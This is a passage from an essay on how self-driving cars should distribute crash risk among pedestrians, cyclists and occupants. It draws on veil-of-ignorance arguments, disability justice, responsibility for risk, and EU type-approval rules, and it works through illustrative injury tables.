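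Moehler disagrees. Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Impartiality and Prioritarianism* (2016) summarises his argument that the veil doesn't generally lead people to deny priority to the worse-off. Each side can be right about some veils, since a chooser who follows maximin gives priority to the worst-off, while one who follows Harsanyi does so only when that improves the average. For traffic, the practical question is how much a measure helps a frail person and how many other people it burdens. Slower driving near pedestrians helps frail people a lot, because they gain the most from each km/h of reduction.

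### People who are missing from the choice

Even a well-chosen set of odds won't help if participants don't think about the vulnerable person. *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 1,272 people looking at self-driving-car scenarios. Participants consistently overlooked people with reduced mobility, represented by wheelchair users, compared with other groups, although they broadly endorsed fairness and diversity in a survey. People may care about someone they barely look at, and they may take in a wheelchair at a glance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that participants have considered a road user's position just because it was in the picture.

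Participants who consider the position of a vulnerable road user may still imagine it badly. Someone who has never used a wheelchair can picture being hit by a car more easily than waiting at every kerb for a driver to notice her. If she also assumes that life with a disability is worth less, she will give disabled road users less protection, and showing her injury rates won't correct that assumption.

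The German survey of lane position by Krügel and Uhl left out children and anyone over 69. Children are also missing from much of the injury data. Monfort and Mueller excluded anyone under 16 because a child's height changes how a vehicle strikes the body, and the analysis behind the German estimate for motorcyclists excluded anyone under 15. Parents can answer for their children, but many parents are also drivers, so their answers may partly reflect their own interests.

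Rawls deliberately set disability aside by assuming that everyone in his theory could cooperate fully in society over a complete life, and he postponed severe disabilities to a later stage. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that social contract theories like his conflate the question of who designs the principles with the question of whom the principles are for. As a result, people who can't take part in the bargaining don't count when the parties choose the basic principles. She argues that addressing their needs later is not enough, because those principles already determine what counts as being badly off.

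A defender of Rawls could say that he was simplifying and never meant to deny disabled people justice. In a traffic experiment, researchers can answer the first part of Nussbaum's objection fairly easily by making "frail pedestrian" one of the positions from the start. Participants might then turn out to be someone who couldn't take part in the study.

Nussbaum's point about measurement is harder to answer. She judges a society by what each person is able to do, including moving freely from place to place, and wants a guaranteed minimum for everybody. A woman who stops going out because traffic frightens her has no traffic risk, so she counts as perfectly safe under the maximin rule even though she can no longer move around freely. The researcher should therefore also report how many people would make a trip under each policy, especially among those with the most to fear.

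The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* raises the related objection that theories of justice have concentrated on what a person's body can't do and neglected the practices that exclude her. In the town, for example, the same two frail pedestrians face a risk of 28 under A and 14 under D, so half the danger under A comes from how the cars drive.

### Listing finer positions

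Listing vulnerable people separately, as in the split example, is better than hoping participants will think of them, but a partial list can mislead. Suppose 2 of the town's 20 cyclists are also frail and face three times the risk of an ordinary cyclist. If the averages for all cyclists stay the same, the figures are as follows.

| Serious injuries a year per 100,000 people | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
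| Frail pedestrians | 28 | 21 | 22 | 14 |
| Frail cyclists | 50 | 25 | 35 | 32.5 |
| Highest risk | 50 | 25 | 35 | 32.5 |

Maximin now selects B again, and no policy meets the cap of 15. D looked best for the worst-off only because the list divided pedestrians by frailty but kept cyclists as one group. The researcher should either divide every role by the same feature or leave all roles undivided.

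There is no natural place to stop dividing road users into positions. Even a position as specific as "manual wheelchair user" covers people who differ widely. *Passable for Whom? (2026)* uses survey answers from people with five kinds of mobility aid, who said whether they could get past obstacles in photographs of pavements. In only 36 of 260 combinations of aid and photograph did at least 80% of that aid's users agree. If the researcher kept dividing until each person had her own position, maximin would depend only on the most fragile person in town, whose risk nobody can estimate. A workable test is to add a division when data support it and it changes which policy some rule selects.

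Leaving the feature out also favors some people over others. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner ignores age, so at 40 km/h it would assign a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old the same expected harm, although their chances of serious injury are 25% and 59% under the US formula. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) describes a similar problem in criminal justice. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores gender overestimates women's risk and keeps more of them in jail. Someone choosing rules behind the veil should know how easily different people are hurt without knowing which of those people they will be.

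Using age to estimate harm is different from using it to decide whose life matters more, but participants may mix the two. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, people were much less willing to be impartial about age than about gender or social status. To check for this, the researcher could describe the position to half the participants as "a pedestrian whose bones break easily" and to the rest as "an elderly pedestrian". If the second group gives her less protection, they are probably valuing her life less because of her age.

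### Recruiting the people affected

Ibrahimi and colleagues call for advisory boards that include people with reduced mobility. Recruiting enough of them for the experiment itself takes deliberate effort, because a representative sample of 1,000 people from the town would contain about 20 frail pedestrians. A percentage based on 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, compared with about 5 points for 400 people.

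Recruiting 400 of these road users doesn't settle how much their votes should count. If the researcher weights them back to 2% of the total, they can't change the result, and if she doesn't, she gives one group extra votes. Their knowledge is more useful than their votes, because before anybody chooses, they can explain which situations are dangerous, correct a misleading description and point out a position that the researcher missed. Users of the same aid disagree, which is a reason to consult many of them rather than one representative.

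### Setting a cap beforehand

A cap agreed before the vote is the most dependable of the remedies, because it protects frail people even if participants overlook them. With a cap of 15 and frail pedestrians listed separately, only D is allowed, no matter how many people would have preferred A.

But somebody has to choose the cap, and people may disagree about it as much as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did about the level of their income floor. The cap can also be impossible to meet, as it was after the frail cyclists were listed, and the fallback rule then matters more than the cap. Choosing the policy with the lowest total would select A again, with the frail cyclists at 50, while choosing the policy that exceeds the cap by the least would select B.

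A relative cap, such as twice the town's average, would avoid the need to choose a number of injuries. In the original split it also selects D, where the frail pedestrians' risk is 1.9 times the average, compared with 2.7 under B and 4.2 under A. But like the equality rule, a relative cap can favour a policy that makes everyone else less safe, so it would also need an absolute limit.

### Insuring against being frail

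The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a different approach in 1981. He imagined people who know their tastes and ambitions but not whether they have a disability, and who all assume the same chance of having one. He asked how much insurance against disability the average person would buy in that position. The state would then tax everyone the price of that insurance and pay the benefits to people who are disabled.

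For traffic, the question becomes how much time or convenience someone would give up on every trip to be better protected if she turned out to be frail. This is better than asking her to pick a rule, because it makes her think about what she would lose. It also suits vulnerability that people know about, since she decides before learning whether she has it.

But Dworkin's scheme doesn't guarantee much cover. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's criticism of Harsanyi's veil also applies to it. A buyer who thinks that money or safety would do her less good if she were disabled will buy little cover against disability, and real disabled people will receive whatever cover the average buyer thought worthwhile.

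The delay needed to protect frail pedestrians also depends on whether cars can recognise them. Suppose that 10 of every 100 residents are pedestrians, 2 of them frail, and that slowing down for one pedestrian delays car occupants by a total of two hours a year. If cars can identify the frail pedestrians and slow down only for them, the total delay is four hours, or 2.4 minutes per resident. If cars have to slow down for all 10 pedestrians, it is 20 hours, or 12 minutes per resident. The other pedestrians benefit too, but less. Protecting people with a rare condition therefore takes little time from each resident if cars can recognise the condition, and much more if they have to slow down for everyone. As a result, a wheelchair user would fare better under the rules than someone with a cane or with brittle bones that no camera can see.

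Cars can recognise places more easily than they can recognise frail people. The Road Safety Foundation recommends that traffic travel at no more than 20 mph where it mixes with pedestrians, and 10 mph where they are especially vulnerable, such as around schools and hospitals. By the US formula, an 80-year-old hit at 10 mph has about the same chance of serious injury, 14%, as a 30-year-old hit at 20 mph. In the town example, the least-total rule would select D instead of A if more than about 73% of pedestrians were frail, as they might be outside a care home. A car could then follow D on that street, protecting frail pedestrians without having to identify them.

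## Weighing who creates the risk, who gains from it and who agreed to it

A table of injury rates shows how much danger each group faces but not where it comes from. In the overtaking example, the cyclist bears 200 points of harm from the close pass because someone in a car wants to get past her.

| Harm per million passes | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger in the self-driving car | 200 | 50 |
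| Cyclist | 20 | 100 |
| Driver of the oncoming car | 20 | 100 |
| Sum | 240 | 250 |

The least-total rule still selects the first policy and maximin the second, because neither rule depends on who is in which row. But someone who wanted to protect the cyclist in the original example might hesitate to choose the second policy here, because it makes the cyclist's risk five times as high to protect the person whose trip creates the danger. Someone behind a veil of ignorance who considers only her own chances has no reason to treat the two tables differently.

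### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson divides the people involved in a risky decision into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have several of these roles. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), he recommends working out who has which role and then looking for ethically troubling combinations. In the overtaking example, the roles are as follows.

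| | Exposed to the risk | Benefits from the trip | Decides how the car passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Yes | Yes | Only by choosing to ride |
| Cyclist | Yes | No | No |
| Oncoming driver | Yes | No | No |
| Company that makes the software | No | Yes | Yes |

The company's position is the most troubling, because it earns money from the trip and sets the gap but faces none of the danger. A typical veil experiment includes the parties in the first three rows but not the company.

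The transport engineer Noah Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, applies Hansson's roles to automated driving. He describes a Google patent in which a self-driving car between a truck and a small car moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less harm. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers. Goodall objects that this transfers risk from one party to another without anyone's consent, even if it makes the road safer overall.

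Following distances raise a similar problem. A car might leave a longer gap behind vehicles that do unusual damage in a crash, so a larger share of its crashes would involve small, cheap cars. If people with low incomes own most of those cars, this sensible safety measure puts more of the danger on them. Goodall doesn't think the longer gap is necessarily wrong, but he wants developers to justify it in moral terms.

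Another Google patent that he discusses gives example scores for deciding whether a car should pull out from behind a truck to see a traffic light. The score for hitting a pedestrian is 100,000 × 0.001% = 1, and the score for losing the camera's current view is 10 × 10% = 1. The numbers are only illustrations, and an engineer could easily raise the pedestrian score, but it still wouldn't show that the pedestrian would suffer the collision while the people in the car would get the better view.

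### Should passengers bear more of the danger?

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Brian Berkey considers the period when self-driving cars will share the road with ordinary ones. He argues that manufacturers should distribute road risks equally among everyone vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. He counts reducing the total harm as usually such a reason.

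In one of his examples, a small car carrying two people has stopped halfway across the lane of a self-driving SUV carrying one person. The SUV can't brake in time and has three options.

| The SUV's option | Its occupant | Other people | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in its lane | Probably a minor injury | The small car's passenger almost certainly dies | About 1 |
| Swerve into a wall | 30% risk of serious injury, 2% risk of death | Unhurt | 0.02 |
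| Cross the opposite lane | 10% risk of a minor injury | 70% chance that a truck swerves into the small car, with a 90% chance that both people in it then die | 1.26 |

An SUV that prioritizes its occupant crosses the opposite lane and probably hits nobody, so the crash may seem to involve only the truck and the small car. Berkey points out that such cars would have fewer crashes partly by causing crashes between other people.

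The least-total rule already selects the wall, so this example doesn't require a separate principle of fairness. Berkey's concern about fairness is that self-driving cars will at first belong mostly to wealthier people, so cars that put their occupants first would shift danger onto people who can't afford one. He objects similarly to large SUVs, which protect the people inside and endanger everyone else, and thinks safety on the road shouldn't be for sale. He would accept the argument that people who switch to self-driving cars deserve more of the benefit because they make the roads safer, if everyone could afford to switch. He also concedes that cheap shared rides could reduce the inequality.

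Berkey goes further for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians endanger nobody just by using the road, and cyclists endanger others only a little, whereas people who ride in cars impose a substantial risk. He therefore thinks that people in cars should bear a greater share of the danger, and that it might even be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian to save several occupants from very serious harm. This is hard to reconcile with his view that reducing total harm takes priority over equality. He says he can't defend the position in detail in the chapter, and a full defence would have to explain why responsibility for creating risk can outweigh the number of people harmed when equality can't.

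Antti Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, offers an explanation based on rights. He argues that a person loses her right not to bear a risk if she voluntarily did something she could have known might create the danger and had a reasonable alternative, even if she doesn't deserve blame. If three students race each other into the road in front of a truck, Kauppinen thinks the driver shouldn't steer into a bystander to save them. But if three marathon runners are on the road because of a misleading sign, he thinks the driver should save the three. The two scenes could look much the same to a camera, and Kauppinen doubts that self-driving cars will soon be able to tell them apart.

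A car can more easily detect that it is carrying a passenger. If it goes out of control through no fault of its user, Kauppinen still considers the user slightly more responsible than a sunbather in the car's path. He suggests that the car might risk the user's life with probability 4/5 and the sunbather's with probability 1/5. In ordinary driving, the car could simply choose a position that gives the passenger the larger share of the risk.

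The condition about reasonable alternatives complicates this. On Kauppinen's account, a wheelchair user who can get to hospital only by car isn't responsible for the danger, but a neighbour who could have walked is. The car would need information about why each of them was travelling. Pedestrians also benefit from traffic when a van restocks their local shop or an ambulance comes for them. On a single trip, the passenger usually gains and the bystander doesn't, but this is less true of traffic as a whole.

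Specialists disagree about responsibility too. In *All things equal* (2025), a study of experts on self-driving vehicles, one participant said that people should be free to cross a public road anywhere without forfeiting their lives, and others vehemently rejected this.

### The helmet case

Goodall also asks what a car should do if it has to hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises harm will always hit the rider with the helmet, because she is better protected. He notes that many people would find this unfair.

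Suppose a collision does 80 points of harm to a rider without a helmet and 48 to a rider with one. If both riders have the same protection, the car picks one at random.

| Expected harm | First rider | Second rider |
|---|---|---|
| Neither wears a helmet | 40 | 40 |
| Only the first wears one | 48 | 0 |
| Both wear one | 24 | 24 |

The first rider is better off without a helmet whatever the second does. Going without one reduces her expected harm from 48 to 40 if the second rider is bareheaded, and from 24 to 0 if the second rider wears a helmet. The same is true for the second rider, so both have a reason to go bareheaded even though both would be safer if they both wore helmets.

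Such dilemmas are very rare, but a car could also consider whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet when deciding how much room to leave. Suppose it hits a bareheaded cyclist in 2 of every million passes, causing 160 points of harm in total. With a helmet and the same gap, the harm to her would fall to 96 points. If the car passes closer because she is better protected and hits her 3 times per million passes, the harm rises to 144. The closer pass takes away three quarters of the helmet's benefit to her and gives the people in cars a safer position on the road.

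A supporter of the least-total rule could say that the calculation should include everyone who would stop wearing a helmet. If enough people did, ignoring helmets would lead to less harm. But this reply doesn't help a cyclist who would wear one anyway and who still gets less space because of her caution. Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, similarly discusses bad incentives, higher risks for particular groups and unfairness as separate problems with minimising harm.

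A veil of ignorance doesn't stop participants from choosing a rule that penalizes helmet use if they have an even chance of being either of two motorcyclists. When only one rider has a helmet, hitting her causes an average of 24 points of harm per rider, compared with 32 if the car chooses at random, so a selfish participant will want the car to hit her. The researcher should instead ask participants to choose the rule first and then decide whether to pay for a helmet. Frailty is different because nobody chooses to have brittle bones, so a car that leaves frail people more room doesn't discourage anyone from taking care.

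### Agreement by people who never took part

Suppose 70% of participants behind a veil of ignorance choose policy B over policy A, and self-driving cars then follow B. A driver who never took part faces more risk than she would have under A, and can reasonably ask why the participants' choice should bind her.

Getting everyone's actual agreement is impossible. If it were required, any resident could stop everyone else from driving in her town, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains. *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019) suggests that people consent to a certain level of risk by taking part in traffic. That consent is weak when someone has to cross a road to buy food. Even people who drive willingly haven't agreed to a particular passing distance by doing so.

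Hypothetical agreement avoids the practical problem, but a promise someone would have made doesn't bind her as a real one does. If rational people would have good reasons to agree to a rule, those reasons already support it. Hansson, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, doubts that the veil gives us any tools for judging risks that we don't have when we know who we are. This seems too dismissive, since an experiment can at least show how much of a disagreement depends on people's positions. In the ventilator study by Huang and colleagues, for example, the difference between age groups disappeared behind the veil.

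Krügel and Uhl suggest that driving software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could count as "aggregate consensus". They argue that these judgements carry moral weight because people make them before they are in a particular traffic situation. That is an advantage over decisions made during one, but averaging people's judgements doesn't mean they agree. If half of a sample wants the car 30 centimetres left of the middle and the other half wants it 30 centimetres right, the average puts it exactly in the middle, where nobody wanted it. A representative sample provides evidence about what other people would say, but it doesn't give their consent. The German survey also left out everyone who failed its comprehension questions.

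Survey answers can also depend heavily on the options offered. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, discuss Bigman and Gray's results on whether cars should save children or elderly people. When participants had to choose between the two, 96.1% chose to save the children. When they could also choose equal treatment, only 22.2% chose to save the children. The equal-treatment option, unlike the others, didn't mention killing, and after Bigman and Gray changed the wording in a second study, 38.8% chose to save the children. It is hard to say which of these three figures represents what the public has agreed to.

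Krügel and Uhl also mention a popular vote, which would have a better claim to authority because every adult could take part, people would know that their answers counted, and a later vote could reverse the result. Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a book, reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, that the public has to decide whom cars should save. An experiment can't replace a vote, but it can inform voters by showing what people choose when they don't know their own position.

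### What could someone reasonably reject?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a test of fairness that doesn't require people to forget who they are. As Kauppinen describes it, an act is permissible if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject if they were looking for terms that others could also accept. Each person objects on her own behalf, and nobody can add together the small objections of many people. She can object to how much harm she would suffer, and also to having had no real chance to avoid it.

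For the town, we can crudely measure each group's objection to a policy by how much lower its injury rate would be under the policy that suits it best.

| Size of the objection | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Car occupants | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Strongest objection | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |

D is now best, although none of the five original rules selected it. But if the objections of pedestrians and cyclists count double because they create so little of the danger, the strongest objections become 20, 5, 8 and 6, and B is best. The answer changes from D to B once pedestrians' and cyclists' objections count about 1.7 times as much as those of people in cars. Scanlon's test relies on judgement, not arithmetic, so it doesn't provide this number.

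Somebody also has to judge which objections are reasonable, and drivers and cyclists will probably disagree. A veil is useful here because it makes people weigh the objections without knowing which will be theirs.

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a similar standard in a template for showing that a system is ethically acceptable. Using a system is acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably object, which depends on who benefits, who is made worse off, and who bears the remaining risk. They illustrate the template with a robotaxi service in a city centre, and they want the people directly affected to help apply it to each system. After a veil experiment, a researcher could similarly ask people in each position for their strongest objection to the winning policy.

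### In everyone's interest beforehand

A person can object to a traffic policy because of their chance of injury or because of the injury itself. If an actual injury were enough to rule out a policy, no policy would be acceptable, because each one injures somebody who would have been safe under another. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore judge self-driving cars by people's prospects before any crash happens.

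The philosopher Patrick Lin raised the concern that self-driving cars might seem to sacrifice some people for the sake of others. If they cut annual US road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000, they might do it by saving 20,000 people and contributing to 4,000 new deaths. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the risks when it is made. A traveller who takes a plane because it is safer than a boat has chosen sensibly even if the plane crashes. If 320 million people all face the same risk, Lin's figures would reduce everyone's yearly chance of dying on the road from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, even for the people who later die in the new crashes.

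The argument holds only if no identifiable group's risk goes up. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin believe that a state can't violate one person's fundamental rights to benefit others, however large the benefit. To test this condition, the next table adds invented injury rates for the town when humans do all the driving.

| Serious injuries a year per 100,000 people | Human drivers | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
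| Pedestrians | 14 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Cyclists | 18 | 20 | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Car occupants | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Population average | 11.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 6.95 | 7.29 |

Policy A prevents the most injuries but raises the cyclists' rate from 18 to 20. A is therefore not in the interest of someone who cycles everywhere, so the argument supports only B, C and D. Some people's risk can also rise while their group's average falls. If frail pedestrians have a rate of 24 with human drivers, A raises it to 28 even though pedestrians as a whole become safer. Berkey gives the example of someone who always travels a road in the same direction, where minimising harm usually means endangering traffic going that way. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* warns that a car that minimises risk from its own perspective may increase the risk to others.

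Yet a selfish person behind a veil with per-person odds would choose A, because it reduces her expected risk from 11.3 to 6.6. She and the cyclist disagree because "beforehand" can mean two things. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin mean before the crash, when the cyclist already knows how she travels. Harsanyi's chooser decides before she knows how she travels. A supporter of Harsanyi would say that this knowledge biases the cyclist, but the cyclist also knows the relevant fact that A makes other people safer by making her less safe.

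B, C and D all make everyone safer than today, so that alone can't settle the choice. Berkey adds that a policy can still be unfair if another would do at least as much good and share it more evenly. Under the encyclopedia entry's stricter standard, exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Two drivers can each accept danger from the other in exchange for being able to drive, but someone who never drives needs a different benefit in return. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that all users of self-driving cars should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would make the people who benefit pay, though money can't compensate someone who has died.

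### Writing these facts into the rules

A defender of the veil can reply that it only has to hide which position each person will occupy. Researchers can still tell participants how much danger each position creates, who benefits from the trip and who chose to wear a helmet. They can also include options such as a responsibility rule, a rule that ignores helmets, or a requirement that no group become less safe than it is today. That requirement would exclude A.

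The researcher can also test whether participants care who creates the risk, who gains from it and who agreed to it. Half could see the original overtaking table and the other half a version with the cyclist's and passenger's risks switched. If both groups make the same choices, participants probably care only about how much risk each person bears, or haven't noticed who creates it. Krügel and Uhl's surveys suggest that the effect could be small, since respondents gave cyclists little or no extra room beyond what the cyclists' vulnerability would explain.

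This reply deals with the missing information but gives a selfish participant no reason to use it. In the town, a responsibility rule that discounts car occupants' risk by 30% selects C. With per-person odds, her expected risk is 6.95 under C and 6.6 under A. She might still choose the responsibility rule if it would make people drive less or take more care. Otherwise she will choose it only if she already believes that people who create danger should bear more of it.

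The veil of ignorance gives people less reason to adopt a view of responsibility just because it suits them. A driver who says that pedestrians should look where they are going has an obvious interest in the answer, and so does a pedestrian who says that drivers should bear the risk. Someone behind the veil could turn out to be either. The veil can therefore be useful even if, as a critic could say, the choice of rule depends entirely on a moral belief about responsibility.

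The company's role is harder to include. The researcher could make its owner one of the positions, but with per-person odds a participant would have almost no chance of being the owner, so the company's profits would hardly affect her choice. A company that runs the experiment also has a conflict of interest before anyone goes behind the veil, because it can choose the options, divide up the positions and set the odds, and any of these can change which policy wins. Somebody who doesn't profit from the cars should therefore make those decisions.

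## Turning the chosen rule into driving behaviour and law

Suppose the town's residents decide, from behind the veil, that self-driving cars should keep total risk low but also give some extra protection to whoever faces the most danger. To program this rule, an engineer needs a number for how much extra protection to give, and she needs to know what the law lets her do with it.

### Deriving the weight

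A simple way to combine the two aims is to choose the policy with the lowest value of

average risk + *w* × highest risk

This is a stripped-down version of the risk cost in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. If the weight *w* is zero, it is the least-total rule, and if *w* is very large, it amounts to the maximin rule. In between, *w* is the increase in average risk that the town will accept to lower the highest risk by one unit. The choice depends on these figures:

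| Serious injuries a year per 100,000 people | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 6.6 | 7.8 | 6.95 | 7.29 |
| Highest risk, three positions | 20 | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Highest risk, frail pedestrians listed separately | 28 | 21 | 22 | 14 |
| Highest risk, frail cyclists listed separately too | 50 | 25 | 35 | 32.5 |

With three positions, A scores 6.6 + 20*w* and C scores 6.95 + 14*w*, so they tie when 6*w* = 0.35, or *w* is about 0.058. C and B tie when 4*w* = 0.85, or *w* is about 0.21. With frail pedestrians listed separately, A and D tie when 14*w* = 0.69, or *w* is about 0.049. The same calculation gives the last row of the table.

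| Positions | A wins | C wins | D wins | B wins | Choice at *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three positions | below 0.058 | 0.058 to 0.21 | never | above 0.21 | C |
| Frail pedestrians separate | below 0.049 | never | above 0.049 | never | D |
| Frail cyclists separate too | below 0.023 | 0.023 to 0.085 | never | above 0.085 | B |

A weight of 0.1 can therefore lead to C, D or B, depending only on how somebody drew up the list of positions. An instruction to use that weight is incomplete without the list.

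The reason is that *w* is added to the weight of a whole group, however small the group is. Cyclists are 20% of road users, so their risk already has a weight of 0.2 in the average. Adding 0.1 makes each cyclist's injury count 1.5 times as much as a car occupant's. Frail pedestrians are only 2% of road users, so the same 0.1 raises their weight from 0.02 to 0.12, and each of their injuries counts six times as much. Someone who accepts a ratio of 1.5 might not accept six. D beats A only if a frail pedestrian's injury counts at least 3.5 times as much as other people's, and asking participants about that ratio would be more honest than asking them about *w*.

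A participant's choice only narrows the weight *w* to a range. Someone who chooses C from the three-position table has a *w* between 0.058 and 0.21. The researcher can narrow this range by changing the numbers in the table. If the participant still prefers C to A when C's average rises to 7.2, their *w* is at least 0.1. Once the researcher has estimated everyone's weight, the median is a reasonable choice because at most half the residents want a higher weight and at most half want a lower one.

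But no weight would make the formula choose D from the three-position table, as some participants might, whereas a risk cap of 13 would select it. If many people choose D, the town should program a cap instead of a weighted formula.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave open whether weights should differ between countries, cultures or even individual users. Letting each owner choose the weights her car uses would bring back the self-interest that the veil was supposed to remove.

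### From a year of traffic to a single pass

The town's figures describe a year of travel by whole groups, while a planner compares paths over the next few seconds. The same weight can have opposite effects at the two scales. In the original overtaking example, the close pass has an average risk of 80 points and a highest risk of 200, and the wide pass has 83.3 and 100. The rule chooses the wide pass if *w* is above 0.033. A weight of 0.05 therefore makes the car pass the cyclist widely, but for the town it selects policy A, which most resembles the close pass.

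The number of people in the scene matters too. Suppose the car also counts seven people on the pavement who face no risk from either pass. The averages fall to 24 and 25, and the rule now favours the wide pass at any weight above 0.01. The cyclist would get more room because of unaffected bystanders. The planner can avoid this by counting only people whose risk the manoeuvre changes.

Caps have a similar problem. A yearly limit of 15 serious injuries per 100,000 people allows each person a 0.015% chance of serious injury a year. If cars pass a cyclist 3,000 times a year, and passing is her only danger, each pass can carry a risk of at most 1 in 20 million. A cyclist whom cars pass 6,000 times a year could face twice the yearly cap even if every car kept to that per-pass limit.

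The engineer can simulate the fleet in the town's traffic with many different weights, add up each group's yearly risk, and use the weight whose results come closest to the policy people chose. This is safer than copying the weight from the experiment. When the traffic changes, she can adjust the weight to keep the distribution of risk close to that policy.

### What the software has to estimate

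The planner also needs a measure of harm that matches what people were asked about. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, and scored harm by the chance of a serious injury. The choice of measure affects how much the car slows down. By Monfort and Mueller's formulas, reducing the impact speed from 50 to 40 km/h cuts a 30-year-old pedestrian's chance of serious injury by nearly half, but her chance of death by more than two thirds. A planner that counts serious injuries will therefore assign less benefit to slowing down than participants who were thinking about deaths would.

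A harm estimate that ignores frailty can also remove a distinction that participants made. Suppose they saw frail pedestrians as a separate position, and their weight of 0.1 led to D. A planner that treats all pedestrians as equally fragile uses only the average pedestrian's risk, so it chooses C at the same weight.

Fairly small errors in estimating risk can change the result. With three positions and a weight of 0.1, the planner would choose A instead of C if it underestimated cyclists' risk by 15%. Geisslinger and colleagues' risk estimates include uncertainty about where other people will go, but leave out errors in detecting them and in controlling the car. The engineer should test whether plausible errors would change the choice, and if they would, somebody has to decide which mistake would be worse.

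Some value judgements are made before the planner has anything to compare, such as how much worse it is to overlook a person than to brake for nothing. Chan and colleagues surveyed the public about this choice. They don't recommend putting the answers into cars, but they point out that none of the German, European or international ethics recommendations explicitly mentions it. A town could give frail pedestrians six times the usual weight, but this would do little for a pedestrian the camera software had already classified as empty road.

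### Driving systems without a weight to set

In a planner like Geisslinger and colleagues', an engineer can change *w*, the weight on the highest risk, by editing one number. Many newer systems rely on a neural network that turns sensor data into a path more or less directly. Developers train the network on recordings of human driving, and often in simulations that reward good driving. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of internal numbers, none of which is *w*.

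Developers can still influence how such a system spreads risk. They can train it on more recordings of drivers who leave cyclists plenty of room, or include the risk formula in the simulation's reward. The recordings contain very few collisions, so the network can't learn much from them about who gets hurt. The simulation needs the same harm estimates as a conventional planner. Even with those estimates, the network only learns to approximate the formula, and it may do so well around ordinary cyclists but badly around someone on a hand-powered tricycle.

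Another approach is to have the network propose several paths and a conventional program score them. This restores an explicit weight, *w*, but it affects only the choice among the proposed paths. If the network never proposes waiting behind the cyclist, no value of *w* will make the car wait.

Whatever the design, testers can work out the weight implied by the finished system's behaviour. A car that takes the wide pass in the overtaking example behaves as if *w* were at least 0.033, and scenes with other numbers would narrow the range. But a system might behave as if *w* were 0.1 in cities and 0.02 on country roads because the drivers it learned from did. In that case it has no single weight, and the developer has to retrain it or justify the difference. Testers also have to repeat the work after each software update, because retraining a network to handle roundabouts better could change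 how it passes cyclists.

### What the rules allow at the end of 2026

The most specific binding text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on type approval, the check that a vehicle model has to pass before manufacturers can sell it. It covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in car parks. Three of its provisions on emergencies bear on the choice of a risk rule:

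- If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not use any "weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans".
- It must not put the protection of people outside the vehicle below the protection of people inside.
- Its strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

The sentence that bans putting occupants first does not stop a manufacturer from making occupants bear more of the danger.

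The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added requirements for automated parking without changing these provisions. Under the new requirements, the manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that its parking system can detect and react to. That minimum size determines how small a child can be before the car no longer reliably stops for her.

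The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the draft of the original regulation, saying its tests focused on other vehicles and didn't sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in cities. If that is right, a car could pass without being tested much on how it drives around the people most at risk.

Two sets of official advice go further but aren't binding. One is from the German government's ethics commission (2017), whose Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. Rule 9 supports something like the least-total rule as a general policy, limited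 by a version of the responsibility rule.

An expert group advising the European Commission published its *20 Recommendations* in 2020. The fifth is to redress inequalities in vulnerability, if necessary by having cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as everyone else. In the sixth, on dilemmas, the group doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, and thought its behaviour could be acceptable if it followed from the way the car distributes risk all the time. This is close to choosing a driving policy first and letting it determine what happens in a crash.

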